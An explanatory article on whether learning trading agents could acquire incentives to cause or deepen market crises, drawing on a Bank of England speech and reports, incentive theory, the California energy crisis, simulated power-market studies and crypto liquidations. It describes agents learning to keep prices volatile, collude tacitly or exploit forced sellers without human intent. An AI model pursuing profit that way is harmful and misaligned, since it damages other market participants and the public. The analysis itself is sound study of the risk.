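# Learned incentives to profit from instability in autonomous optimizing agents

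## Background: markets, learning agents and the Bank of England's warning

A learned incentive to profit from instability is a tendency that a self-taught program might acquire in an environment it shares with others, such as a market. A trading program with this incentive earns more while the market is in crisis, and so comes to favour actions that make a crisis more likely or deeper. This can happen even when its designers ask only for profit, if the program gains from instability, can cause it, gains more than causing it costs, can learn this from experience, and nothing stops it. Economists call a human version of this predatory trading, in which one trader exploits or brings about another's forced sale. The worry about machines is more recent. Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, described how a trading program might come to amplify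 a market shock because doing so is profitable. Hall sits on the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. A year later, the Committee included the possibility in the Bank's official report *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025).

### Liquidity, borrowing and forced sales

A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts in it without moving the price much. Suppose buyers of a company's shares have left standing offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99, another 1,000 at £9.98, and so on, a penny at a time. Someone who sells 500 shares gets £9.99 for all of them and leaves the best offer unchanged. Someone who sells 5,000 uses up every offer from £9.99 to £9.95, so the best price left for the next seller is £9.94. That five-pence drop is the sale's price impact, the change in price caused by the trade itself rather than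 by news about the company. In a thinner market, with offers for only 100 shares at each penny, the same sale would use up every offer down to £9.50 and leave a best price of £9.49.

Traders often buy with borrowed money, which can turn small price falls into large ones. Suppose a fund has £20 million of its own, borrows £80 million and buys £100 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own stake to stay at or above 15% of the holding. If the share price falls 10%, the holding is worth £90 million but the debt is still £80 million, which leaves a stake of £10 million, or 11%. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for enough cash to bring the stake back to 15%, in this case £3.5 million. If the fund doesn't have the cash, it has to sell about £23 million of shares at whatever price it can get and use the proceeds to repay debt.

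This forced sale pushes the price down further. The lower price shrinks the stakes of other funds that hold the same shares with borrowed money, and their lenders make calls too. An initial fall of 10% can end as a fall of 15% or 20%. This is called amplification, which means behaviour that makes the effect of a shock larger, whatever the motive. The funds in this example amplify the fall even though they do not want the price to drop.

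Other traders want the price to fall because they hold short positions. To take a short position, a trader borrows a share, sells it, and buys it back later to return it. If she sells at £10 and buys back at £8, she makes £2, less the fee for the loan. If the price has risen to £13, she loses £3 plus the fee.

Market makers are firms that stand between buyers and sellers, offering to buy and to sell at the same time. One might bid £9.99 for a share and ask £10.01, earning two pence each time it buys and sells at those prices. It relies on this gap for its income and tries not to hold many shares for long, because a sharp price move can wipe out thousands of such gains. So when prices move sharply, a market maker tends to widen the gap or withdraw its offers, and liquidity disappears at about the time forced sellers need it most.

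### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

In supervised learning, a program trains on past examples paired with the right answers, such as a morning's orders and the price that followed, until its guesses come close. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers. Training makes it more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward.

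At each step the agent observes a state, such as the current price and its own holdings and cash. It picks an action, such as buying 100 shares, selling 100 or doing nothing. It then receives a reward, a single number that for a trading agent is usually the profit or loss on that step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this policy. The horizon is how far into the future the agent is trained to consider rewards. A short horizon covers the next trade or two, while a long one includes profits that arrive hours or weeks later.

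Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the total reward it can expect if it takes that action there and acts as well as it knows how from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step away counts relative to an immediate one, and therefore how far ahead the agent looks.

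Suppose the learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent pays £1 in costs to buy a share, reaching a state whose best action it values at £10. If its estimate of the value of buying starts at zero, the first update raises it to 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10), or £4. The second raises it to £6, and with repetition it settles near £8. With γ at zero, the estimate would settle at −£1 and the agent would stop buying. The agent therefore learns to accept an immediate loss only if γ gives enough weight to the gains that follow.

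The formula does not record how a profitable state came about. If a state is profitable, the actions that lead to it rise in value, whether the agent came across that state by chance or produced it. Real markets have far too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, but good states still raise the value of the states and actions that preceded them.

### Val and Flo

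Hall was a trader before joining the Committee, hired in the mid-1990s as a physicist with no experience of finance. The speech is a trader's thought experiment. Hall begins by defining a stable system as one that absorbs outside shocks and an unstable system as one that amplifies them. Hall also distinguishes market instability from financial instability, since wild price swings can damage the financial system but do not always do so.

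Hall's argument starts from two stock examples in AI research. In 2014 researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a human to notice, and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall called this model failure, since the network did not do the job its makers gave it. The other example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up using the whole universe to make them. That machine does its job perfectly, and the fault lies in the goal. Hall concluded that training increases whatever the reward measures. For an individual trader, that measure is return. The public's interest is in a stable and efficient market, and the two can diverge when return is optimized hard enough.

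He then divided traders into two types, though he admitted that the distinction is less clear among real traders. A value trader works out what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs, which moves the price towards its fair level. A flow-analysis trader studies who is about to buy or sell and why, such as which funds have limits on their losses and which must adjust their holdings at the end of the month. If an asset is already cheap but more selling is on the way, the flow-analysis trader sells too, which drives the price further from its fair level.

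"Val" is a neural network that does the value trader's work. Its developers train it on the history of prices and economic data, add limits on risk and losses, and then refine it with human feedback. Hall pointed out that this process leaves it with a reward function nobody can state. Val does well, and money moves to it from human rivals, who leave the business, as had already happened in the race to trade on economic data releases. Prices become more accurate, but the market becomes more brittle because so much of it now depends on one kind of model and on the borrowing needed to profit from it. Hall's precedent was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates. It nearly collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the US Federal Reserve coordinated its rescue. Val can therefore amplify a shock, but only when similar models make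 the same mistake, and it loses money when that happens.

The speech is relevant here because of "Flo", a neural network that trades by flow analysis. High-frequency trading programs, which trade in fractions of a second, already do this in a limited way. They read the list of standing orders, send small orders to see how others respond, or spot a large institution's selling and join in. Hall imagined developers training Flo by reinforcement learning in a market full of other agents, so that it learns how those agents react. A sudden imbalance of supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can profit from one, and training will reinforce whatever behaviour earned the profit. Hall asked why Flo would not then act to make such imbalances more likely or larger. At the extreme, it might learn that an unstable market offers the best profits, which would give it an incentive to amplify any shock. Nobody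 would notice this behaviour until a shock arrived.

In Q-learning terms, "market under stress" has become a high-value state, and the actions that bring it on or prolong it have gained value too. The mechanism is sound in principle, but Hall's rhetorical question has possible answers. Flo might trade too little to move prices, or lose more by pushing them down than it makes back. It might also never have experienced a crisis to learn from. Hall did not work through these possibilities, and the speech contains no market model that could be used to check them.

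The warning also contains two claims: that an agent could make a shock worse after it has begun, and, more strongly, that it could make shocks more likely. The first requires only selling into a fall, while the second requires taking losses in a calm market to profit from a crisis that may not come. Hall asked about both, but in his conclusion he mentioned only amplifying shocks from outside. He granted that human traders face the same temptation in principle and that market-abuse rules exist to deal with it, but Flo could behave this way without anyone having planned it.

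### The Committee's report

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee adopted the stronger claim in its April 2025 report. It wrote that if firms let advanced trading models act with more autonomy, the models might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. The models might also learn that stress events bring more opportunities for profit, and act to make such events more likely. The Committee added that collusion and other market manipulation could emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness.

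This warning takes up a few sentences of a thirty-page document, and the Committee supported it with neither an incident nor an experiment. Most of what the Committee wrote about markets concerns herding, in which many agents act alike at the same time, whether or not they gain from the result. Firms that rely on the same few models or data sets could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. The two dangers need different remedies, because a greater variety of models would reduce herding but would not address a single agent that earns more in a crisis.

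The speech and the report both describe a possibility. Hall said that the risks lay in future uses of such systems and that he saw nothing like this in the market in 2024. The Committee used conditional language throughout its report and noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production.

### What trading firms use learning for

Trading firms have used statistical prediction for decades, and much of what they now call AI does the same job with better tools. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator of firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found that machine learning was widely used, but nearly all of it was supervised. The firms mostly used simple regressions, with inputs such as the size and balance of the order book, recent trends and volatility. Most of them considered reinforcement learning promising. Hall's understanding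 was that some firms used deep learning to discover trading signals, which they then fed into conventional, more predictable programs.

The Committee's inquiries a year later found much the same. Trading firms and systematic hedge funds (funds that trade by quantitative rules) had moved from linear models to decision trees and neural networks, but had not found one technique that worked best in every case. Where they used neural networks, they mostly embedded them in rules-based systems with a human involved. This matters for Flo's case because a model that only forecasts prices receives no reward for its own trades, so training cannot teach it that causing instability is profitable. Such a model can still amplify a shock if the rules around it include a stop-loss that many other firms also use.

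Some firms were experimenting with neural networks that trade with minimal human involvement, but the Bank of England report lists several obstacles. An autonomous trader has to decide when and how much to trade, respond to others in real time and stay within the law, and learning all of this takes far more good data than learning to predict. Such data are scarce in many markets, and networks behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training, such as a crisis. Because history contains few crises, it is harder for an agent to learn from historical data that they are profitable. This obstacle is weaker for an agent that trains in a simulated market, as Hall imagined for Flo, because the designers can simulate as many crises as they like.

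In October 2025 a member of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked Hall whether autonomous AI trading was in use (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Hall replied that it was, though it was "very early days", and that quantitative and high-frequency market making would probably adopt the newest technology first. He described two risks: successful models might crowd out all others and leave the market brittle, or a model might have a flaw that surfaces only when conditions change. Both risks apply to Val, and Hall did not mention Flo's incentive in that answer. Elsewhere in the hearing he said that the Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from the AI that firms had already adopted. A system-wide stress test had taken place, but it was not built around AI, and he called the scenarios, to some extent, a thought experiment.

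### Deployment at the end of 2026

AI adoption has grown a good deal since then, but autonomy in trading has grown much less. The newest large survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series conducted with the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski's October report on the survey, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), puts adoption at 86%. The figure in the 2024 survey was 75%, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024).

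*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that 80% of the firms that responded to the survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the coming year. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions on its own.

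These numbers are consistent with the testimony and the earlier inquiries, and they make it unlikely that anything like Flo is trading widely in London. They do not show whether any particular firm uses such an agent. They also count firms rather than trades, and a few large market makers could matter more than ninety banks and insurers. Finally, they do not separate out reinforcement learning, which a firm could use inside an order-execution program without thinking of the result as an AI agent.

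*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The same month, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. Much of the visible progress is in research, before any order reaches the market. Man Group, a large investment manager, confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed a system called AlphaGPT, which according to the CFA Institute works autonomously to generate trading ideas, write the code for them and test them on past data.

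Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster than the banks are. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* dates the first connections between AI agents and brokers' platforms to roughly the first half of 2026, and online tutorials now show customers how to set them up. One customer's agent trades far too little to move the price of a widely traded share, so it could hardly profit by causing a crisis, but thousands of agents reacting alike could move prices. When the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden spoke of a "market meltdown", as The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reported in June, she was talking about this kind of herding more than any agent's interest in disorder.

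## When profiting from a crisis becomes a reason to cause one

A trading agent that does well in a crisis would not necessarily cause one. It would have to be able to cause a crisis, the gain would have to outweigh the risk, and it would have to discover the strategy. A glazier, for example, earns more after a hailstorm but cannot make it hail. He can break windows himself, but a few extra jobs may not be worth the risk of arrest, and even if they were, he might never think of it.

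An agent has an incentive to cause instability when making a crisis more likely or deeper would raise its expected reward, even after subtracting any losses from the attempt. Gaining from a crisis, as a short seller does in a falling market, does not by itself create this incentive. Neither does being able to influence one, as a large seller can in a thin market. The agent has learned to act on the incentive only if training has made destabilizing actions more frequent because of the profits that followed them.

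The incentive depends on both the reward and the market, so a risk manager could look for it before the agent places any orders. What the agent learns depends on what happened in training. It may never discover an incentive that exists, or it may pick up a harmful, unprofitable habit because a crisis happened to follow one of its early sales.

When an agent learns an incentive to cause a crisis, no person has planned the harm, unlike when someone orders a program to crash a thin market. But a firm that finds out what its agent is doing and leaves it running for the profits has crossed into deliberate misuse.

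### The path from action to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal way to draw these distinctions. It represents an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility (here, its reward), and the rest are other relevant variables. In a diagram for Flo, the imaginary flow-trading network in Hall's speech, arrows run from its orders to market stress and from market stress to its profit. Arrows also run from its orders to trading costs and from trading costs to profit. Another arrow runs from outside news, such as a bank failure, to market stress, but none runs from Flo's orders to the news.

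A variable has "value of control" for an agent if the agent would earn more if it could choose the variable's value. Flo would profit from being able to arrange a bank failure, so the failure has value of control for Flo even though Flo cannot influence it. An earlier definition counted any value of control as an incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized that definition for including events the agent cannot bring about, which overstates the incentives that shape its behaviour.

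The replacement is the "instrumental control incentive". Suppose the agent could choose an action's effect on some variable X separately from all the action's other effects. If that choice would matter to its expected utility, it has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

Both expectations are conditioned on what the agent observes when it decides. U is the utility the agent gets by following the policy. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have under decision d, while the agent's actual decision and that decision's other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

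Their own example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. Flo's diagram has the same structure, with market stress in place of opinions and profit in place of clicks.

The path requirement excludes side effects. A program rewarded only for completing a client's sales on time may destabilize the market whenever it runs, but the instability does not affect its reward, so it has no incentive to cause it.

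A path is necessary for an incentive to destabilize, but it isn't enough. The definition's inequality holds for an agent that would rather prevent crises as well as for one that would rather have them. Val, the value-trading network in the same speech, loses money when prices move far from fair value. Its orders affect market stress, which affects its profit, but that path gives it an incentive to keep the market calm. The definition also isolates the effect that passes through X, so it leaves out what the agent pays along other paths, such as trading costs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph alone doesn't measure an incentive's strength. They add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in such diagrams, which is a limitation in a market where other traders adapt.

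A practical test is whether the action would still be worth taking if it had no effect on the crisis. An agent that sells because it needs cash would still have reason to sell, whatever damage the sale does. If the sale is worthwhile only because it makes a crisis more likely or more severe, the agent has an incentive to destabilize.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can sell heavily in a calm market. Selling costs it 1 in fees and price impact and raises the chance of a crisis from 2% to 5%. A crisis pays the agent 50 and costs everyone else 1,000.

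| | Agent does nothing | Agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | 2% | 5% |
| Expected profit from a crisis | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Cost of selling | 0 | 1.0 |
| Expected reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected reward if crisis profit counts at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss to others | 20 | 50 |

Selling makes a crisis 3 percentage points more likely, and the agent makes 50 from a crisis, so selling adds 1.5 to its expected profit from one. Since selling costs 1, on average the agent gains 0.5 and everyone else loses 30. Training gives that loss no weight because none of it enters the agent's reward.

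The crisis profit arrives after the cost, so an agent with a short horizon gives it less weight. If future reward counts at 0.6 of its value, the extra crisis profit is worth only 0.9 and selling is no longer worthwhile. A discount factor of 0.95 per step gives about that weight to profit from a crisis ten steps away. Shortening the horizon is therefore an obvious remedy, but it can work only where the gain comes well after the cost.

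In general, selling pays when

w × Δp × G > c

where w is the weight on future reward, Δp the increase in the chance of a crisis, G the agent's profit from one, and c the cost of selling. With no discounting and the other numbers unchanged, the agent needs a crisis profit above 33, or an increase of more than 2 percentage points in the chance of a crisis.

It takes much less to deepen a crisis that has already begun than to cause one. If a sale costing 1 raises the agent's crisis profit from 50 to 52, the agent gains from the sale at any weight above one half. The weaker of the two warnings in Hall's speech, that an agent might amplify an outside shock, is therefore also the more likely to come true.

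### The five conditions and the objections to them

The argument that a learning agent will destabilize its market rests on five premises:

1. The agent earns more if a crisis comes than if it does not.
2. Its own actions can make a crisis likelier or deeper.
3. What it expects to gain by such actions exceeds what they cost it.
4. Its training can lead it to discover this.
5. Nobody and nothing stops it.

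Each of the five can fail. The first three together make up the incentive, the fourth turns it into behaviour, and the fifth lets that behaviour reach the market.

Profits made in a crisis can be lost if the firm on the other side of the trade collapses, the exchange cancels the trade, or a regulator takes the money back. This risk is a serious deterrent for a human trader. It has less effect on a learning agent whose reward is the profit recorded at the end of each step, because the agent receives that reward before anyone defaults or sues. An agent that trains in a simulator without defaults will not encounter the problem.

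Most agents are also too small to cause a crisis. The market for a large company's shares or for US government debt absorbs enormous orders on an ordinary day. But an agent whose policy responds to the state of the market can wait until liquidity is thin and other traders are close to forced sales, when it needs less size to have an effect. The premise is therefore plausible for a few large firms in fragile markets, but for almost no one else.

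The cost of moving a price is a more general obstacle. A trader who sells shares to push the price down receives less for each successive share, then pushes the price up again by buying them back. This round trip tends to lose money by itself, so she usually needs another source of profit, such as a contract that pays when the price falls or, in predatory trading, another trader's forced sale.

The rarity of crises may be the biggest difficulty for an agent learning from real trades. In the example above, telling a 5% crisis rate from a 2% rate takes about 585 trials of each action, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each trial lasts a month, the 1,170 trials take nearly a century. Finding out that selling is profitable takes even more, about 5,300 trials of each action at the same standard of evidence, because its net advantage is 0.5,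 only a third of the extra crisis profit.

The same noise affects a reinforcement-learning agent, even though it does not run significance tests. If the agent tries selling 20 times, there is a 36% chance that no crisis follows any of the sales. In that case, selling will look like a pure loss, and the agent may stop trying it.

A simulator removes much of this difficulty, since at one trial a second the 1,170 trials take less than 20 minutes. But the agent may learn to exploit a weakness that exists only in the simulator, so what it learns may not work in real markets. An agent can also get feedback without a full crisis if small disturbances bring small profits. An agent built on a large language model may need few trials or none, since its training text includes accounts of how people have profited from moving thin markets.

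Risk limits at the agent's own firm, brokers cutting off credit, trading halts at exchanges, and laws against manipulation could all stop such an agent. These defences work best against conduct that somebody can recognize as abnormal. But a large sale at the market price looks much the same whether the seller wants cash or wants to cause a crisis, and a trained network contains no written record of its intent, such as an email, that would show the difference.

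### Option holders and market makers

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price up to some date. Suppose a share trades at £100 and a fund pays £2 for the right to sell one at £90. If the price drops to £70, the option is worth at least £20 and the fund has made at least £18. The fund gains from a crash, but with options on only a few thousand shares of a heavily traded company, it has no way to cause one. Many holders do not gain overall, because they own the shares and bought the options as insurance, so whether an agent benefits from a crash depends on its reward on everything it holds.

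The size of the fund's position can change whether it gains from causing a fall. If the fund has options on ten million shares and owns none, each further pound off the price below £90 is worth £10 million to it. A sale that loses £3 million by itself could then be profitable overall, but only because it lowers the price, so the fund would have an incentive to destabilize the market.

*Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) examines a parallel case involving liquid staking tokens, which are tradable claims on cryptocurrency that its owners have locked up to help run a blockchain. An attacker who can make a token's price fall can profit by shorting the token, betting on the fall in a prediction market, or collecting the collateral of borrowers whom the fall pushes into default. Shorting exposes her to borrowing costs, random price moves, the cost of trading in size, and the risk of losing her own collateral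 if the price rises first. These frictions belong in c, and they can make an otherwise profitable attack lose money.

A market maker widens the gap between its buying and selling prices when the market is volatile. It can profit from a crisis in which prices bounce up and down, but it loses money if prices keep moving in one direction and its holdings lose more than the gap brings in.

A market maker that withdraws its offers in a crisis amplifies the shock, but withdrawing would protect it from losses even if doing so had no effect on the market. By the test above, avoiding those losses is not an incentive to destabilize. A market maker that withdrew in a calm market to widen the gap between buying and selling prices would have such an incentive, but it would need a large share of the business, because otherwise its competitors would take the trades.

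### California, 2000–01

Electricity is hard to store, and a power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. In California's new wholesale market, most customers paid fixed retail rates, so they had no reason to use less power when the wholesale price jumped. Under these conditions, a generator can profit by selling less power.

Suppose a company owns plants that can produce 1,000 megawatts at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price is $60. The company earns $10,000 an hour. On a hot afternoon, with every other plant near its limit, it holds back 200 megawatts and the price rises to $150. It now earns $100 on each of 800 megawatt-hours, or $80,000 an hour. Economists call this the exercise of market power. It meets the test because, without the effect on the price, holding back cheap power would only lose the company sales.

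In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated how much market power added to spending on electricity. They compared actual prices with the prices that would have prevailed if every company had sold power whenever the price exceeded its cost of producing more. Spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, 21% to higher production costs and 20% to the extra profit that low-cost plants would have earned even under competition.

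They also pointed out that companies with very small market shares can have market power when demand hardly responds to price and capacity is short. This weakens the objection that most agents are too small, but only at those times. Borenstein and colleagues found nearly competitive prices in the lower-demand months of the market's first two years.

Their method measures the whole market's departure from competitive pricing, so it also includes the effects of confusion and bad judgment, and it does not identify which company did what. Spending would have tripled between the summers of 1998 and 2000 even in a perfectly competitive market, because production costs rose so much.

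In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) concluded that manipulation had been significant but would not have succeeded without underlying dysfunction in the market. They named a supply shortage and a badly flawed market design as the root causes. They also found that sellers had bid inflated prices and withheld power by asking more than it was worth.

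The energy company Reliant needed natural gas at Topock, a trading point on the California border. FERC's staff found that Reliant often bought and sold many times the gas it needed in quick bursts. The bursts pushed the price up, and Reliant sold near the top, which reduced the overall cost of the gas it kept. Over three months it took part in nearly half the spot trades at Topock on the main online platform. The staff estimated that without this activity gas would have cost $8.54 less per million British thermal units in December 2000. Electricity buyers paid more too, because the gas price helped to set the electricity price. The practice did not violate Reliant's licence to sell gas, which contained no explicit rule against it.

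Traders at Enron, the energy trading company that collapsed in 2001, pushed the price of physical gas up and then down by only about ten cents per million British thermal units. Enron made more than $3 million because it also held a large position in financial contracts whose value depended on that price. The market for physical gas was thin, so the price was cheap to move, while the market for the financial contracts was much deeper, so Enron could build up a large bet on a price it could influence. In the terms of the worked example, c was small and G was large.

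These cases support the first three premises, at least for fragile markets and large companies. They are weaker evidence that anyone wanted the crisis itself. California's utilities had to keep selling at fixed retail rates while paying higher wholesale prices. One went bankrupt and another threatened to. Generators profited from scarcity, but they gained nothing from a customer that could not pay its bills, so the bankruptcy was a side effect of the high prices they wanted. An agent may therefore have an incentive to cause only some parts of a crisis.

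There is also stronger evidence that manipulation worsened the crisis than that it caused it. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements*, a later summary of the case, states that manipulation "prolonged and exacerbated" the economic harm. Because people made the decisions, the crisis cannot show whether a program would discover the same opportunities.

### Learning agents in simulated power markets

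In *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run 48 identical simulated grid batteries with a combined output of 2.4 gigawatts. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, but this narrows the price swings it profits from. They varied the number of owners from one to 48. Each agent started from a policy that minimized the total cost of fuel and then trained on its own revenue alone.

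Although nobody had asked the agents to keep prices volatile, a single owner learned to charge and discharge its batteries more slowly. Prices swung more as a result, the owner earned more, and the grid burned more expensive fuel. As the researchers divided the batteries among more owners, each had less influence on the price and the effect faded.

Even the single owner smoothed demand somewhat, making prices less volatile than if the batteries had sat idle, though more volatile than under competitive behaviour. Any claim that an agent destabilizes a market therefore needs a baseline. The most useful one is how the agent would act if it ignored its own effect on prices. By that standard, the single owner had an incentive to keep the market unstable.

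The experiment is better evidence for the incentive than for an agent's ability to discover it in a real market. Brock and colleagues wanted to calculate how the agents would behave in equilibrium, and their method used the simulated market's equations to compute how each change of policy would affect revenue. A company trading on a real grid has no such equations. However, the paper cites an analysis of past bids in California which concluded that storage operators there may already be influencing prices. A grid operator would also find it hard to prove that a battery's bids were meant to influence prices. It can compare a gas plant's bid with the price of gas, but a battery's cost of selling now is the profit it might have made by selling later, which nobody can observe.

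In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a market in which four agents, acting as generators, learned from experience how to bid. They bid 100,000 times in each of 18 versions of the market, which had different demand, costs and limits on the power lines. Each generator observed only its own output, its own profit and the prices across the network. Where the lines restricted the flow of power, prices ended up well above what they would have been if every generator had bid its true cost.

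The researchers examined three of these cases closely and found signs of tacit collusion in two. In tacit collusion, companies keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers forced one generator to compete harder, others punished it by cutting their bids for a while, which reduced its profit, and then returned to their old bids. The third case showed no such punishment, and its high prices probably came from the layout of the network.

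Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and hardly any memory. The punishments disappeared, as expected of agents that give little weight to the future and cannot remember a rival's behaviour, but the bids did not reliably fall. This weakens the case that shorter horizons would remove the incentive to destabilize. A generator that bids high collects the higher price in the same auction, so the discount factor does not reduce that reward. Learning is also far easier than in the worked example, because feedback arrives in every round rather than in one round out of fifty. Since they shortened the memory and the horizon together, the result does not show what either change would do separately.

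A price cap can reduce the gain from high electricity prices, though high prices are not always a crisis. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) trained a generation company's bidding agent and found that the share of capacity under its control affected the average price. A cap at about double the average market price greatly reduced this effect. In the worked example, a similar limit that cut the crisis profit from 50 to 30 would make selling a losing move.

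Proving that a real company has withheld power remains difficult. Lo Schiavo (2026) discusses this difficulty in *ARERA'S Investigation on Economic withholding in the Italian Day-Ahead Electricity Market (2023-2024)*, an account of an inquiry by Italy's energy regulator.

### Bonuses for liquidating crypto loans

Crypto lending comes closer to a market that pays programs when prices fall. The lender is usually a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. It cannot pursue a borrower who disappears, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may act as a liquidator, repaying part of the debt and taking collateral worth more than the repayment. The difference is the liquidator's bonus. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* that the bonus exists to make liquidators act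 quickly once a loan becomes risky.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, as collateral when one ether is worth $3,000. The contract sets the borrowing limit at 80% of the collateral's value, or $24,000, and the borrower takes out $22,000. The ratio of the limit to the debt, known as the health factor, is 1.09. If ether falls to $2,700, the limit drops to $21,600, the health factor drops to 0.98, and the loan can be liquidated. A liquidator who repays half the debt, $11,000, receives ether worth that amount plus an 8% bonus, or $11,880 in total, and makes $880 before fees.

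Qin and colleagues counted 28,138 liquidations, with total proceeds of about $807 million, over two years on four platforms that held more than 85% of Ethereum's lending market. Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) found in *Liquidations* that a move of only 3% in an asset's price could make more than $10 million of loans on the Compound platform eligible for liquidation.

Liquidations can also cause more liquidations. Many liquidators borrow the money they need and repay it within a single transaction, so they sell the collateral immediately. *Systemic fragility in decentralised markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that these sales move prices temporarily and permanently. It describes a feedback much like a chain of margin calls, in which the sales lower the prices that lending contracts use to value collateral and so make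 other loans eligible for liquidation.

A liquidator has an incentive to cause instability if starting such a chain would be profitable. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) models this case. No loan is yet eligible for liquidation, so the liquidator first sells some of the collateral asset to push down its price. The liquidator's profit jumps once the sale is large enough to bring the health factor down to 1, and larger sales increase it further. A smaller sale lowers the price but gives the liquidator no collateral to seize.

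Such an opportunity is hard to find through small experiments because of the threshold, but it is easy to calculate. On a public blockchain, anyone can read the size of a loan, its collateral and the price at which it becomes eligible for liquidation. A designer can give a learning agent this information, or build a simulator from it, so that the agent can learn without waiting for a rare crisis.

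The model assumes, however, that the collateral trades in only one place. In reality, other traders would buy it at the lower price and sell it elsewhere, which pushes the price back up. The liquidator who pays to push the price down also has no special claim on the bonus, so a rival could take it. Qin and colleagues found that 74% of liquidations paid an above-average transaction fee, which suggests that liquidators compete to get there first. *Your Loss is My Gain* concentrates on short positions partly because a short seller profits from the fall without having to beat other liquidators.

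The liquidation bots that Qin and colleagues describe watch prices and act when a loan becomes eligible for liquidation. They gain when prices fall, but a bot that can only repay debts and claim collateral cannot cause a fall. A learning agent that could also trade the collateral asset would have a way to cause one, and its reward would already include the liquidation bonus.

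## Predatory trading: the economic theory

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), published nearly twenty years before Hall's speech, explains how a trader can profit from a rival's forced sale. The trader sells at the same time as the rival, which deepens the fall in price, and buys back once the rival has finished selling. The profit comes from the forced seller's losses, so the trader needs no options or other side bet. This avoids a problem described in the previous section, that a round trip tends to lose money by itself.

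### The model

Large traders and long-term investors trade a single risky asset. Each of its S shares will pay an uncertain amount at a final date, with an expected value of μ. The large traders, such as hedge funds and banks' trading desks, know that their orders move the price and plan accordingly. The long-term investors, such as pension funds, respond only to the current price and do not try to profit from its swings.

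Long-term investors will hold more of the asset only if it gets cheaper. At a price of p they want (μ − p)/λ shares between them, where λ measures how illiquid the market is. If the large traders hold X shares in total, the long-term investors must hold the remaining S − X, and they will do so at a price of

p = μ − λ(S − X)

Each share that the large traders sell therefore lowers the price by λ, and each share they buy raises it by λ.

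Each large trader has limited capital, so it can hold at most x̄ shares. Without this limit, the large traders would buy until the price reached μ. Together they can trade up to A shares per unit of time at the going price, and a trader that exceeds its part of that total pays a penalty. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare this limit on trading speed to the delay while an order book refills or a dealer telephones customers one at a time.

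At some point, one or more of the large traders fall into distress and have to sell everything they hold. The others learn of this immediately. They often do better by selling first, even though a price that is already below μ and about to fall further would seem to give them a reason to buy.

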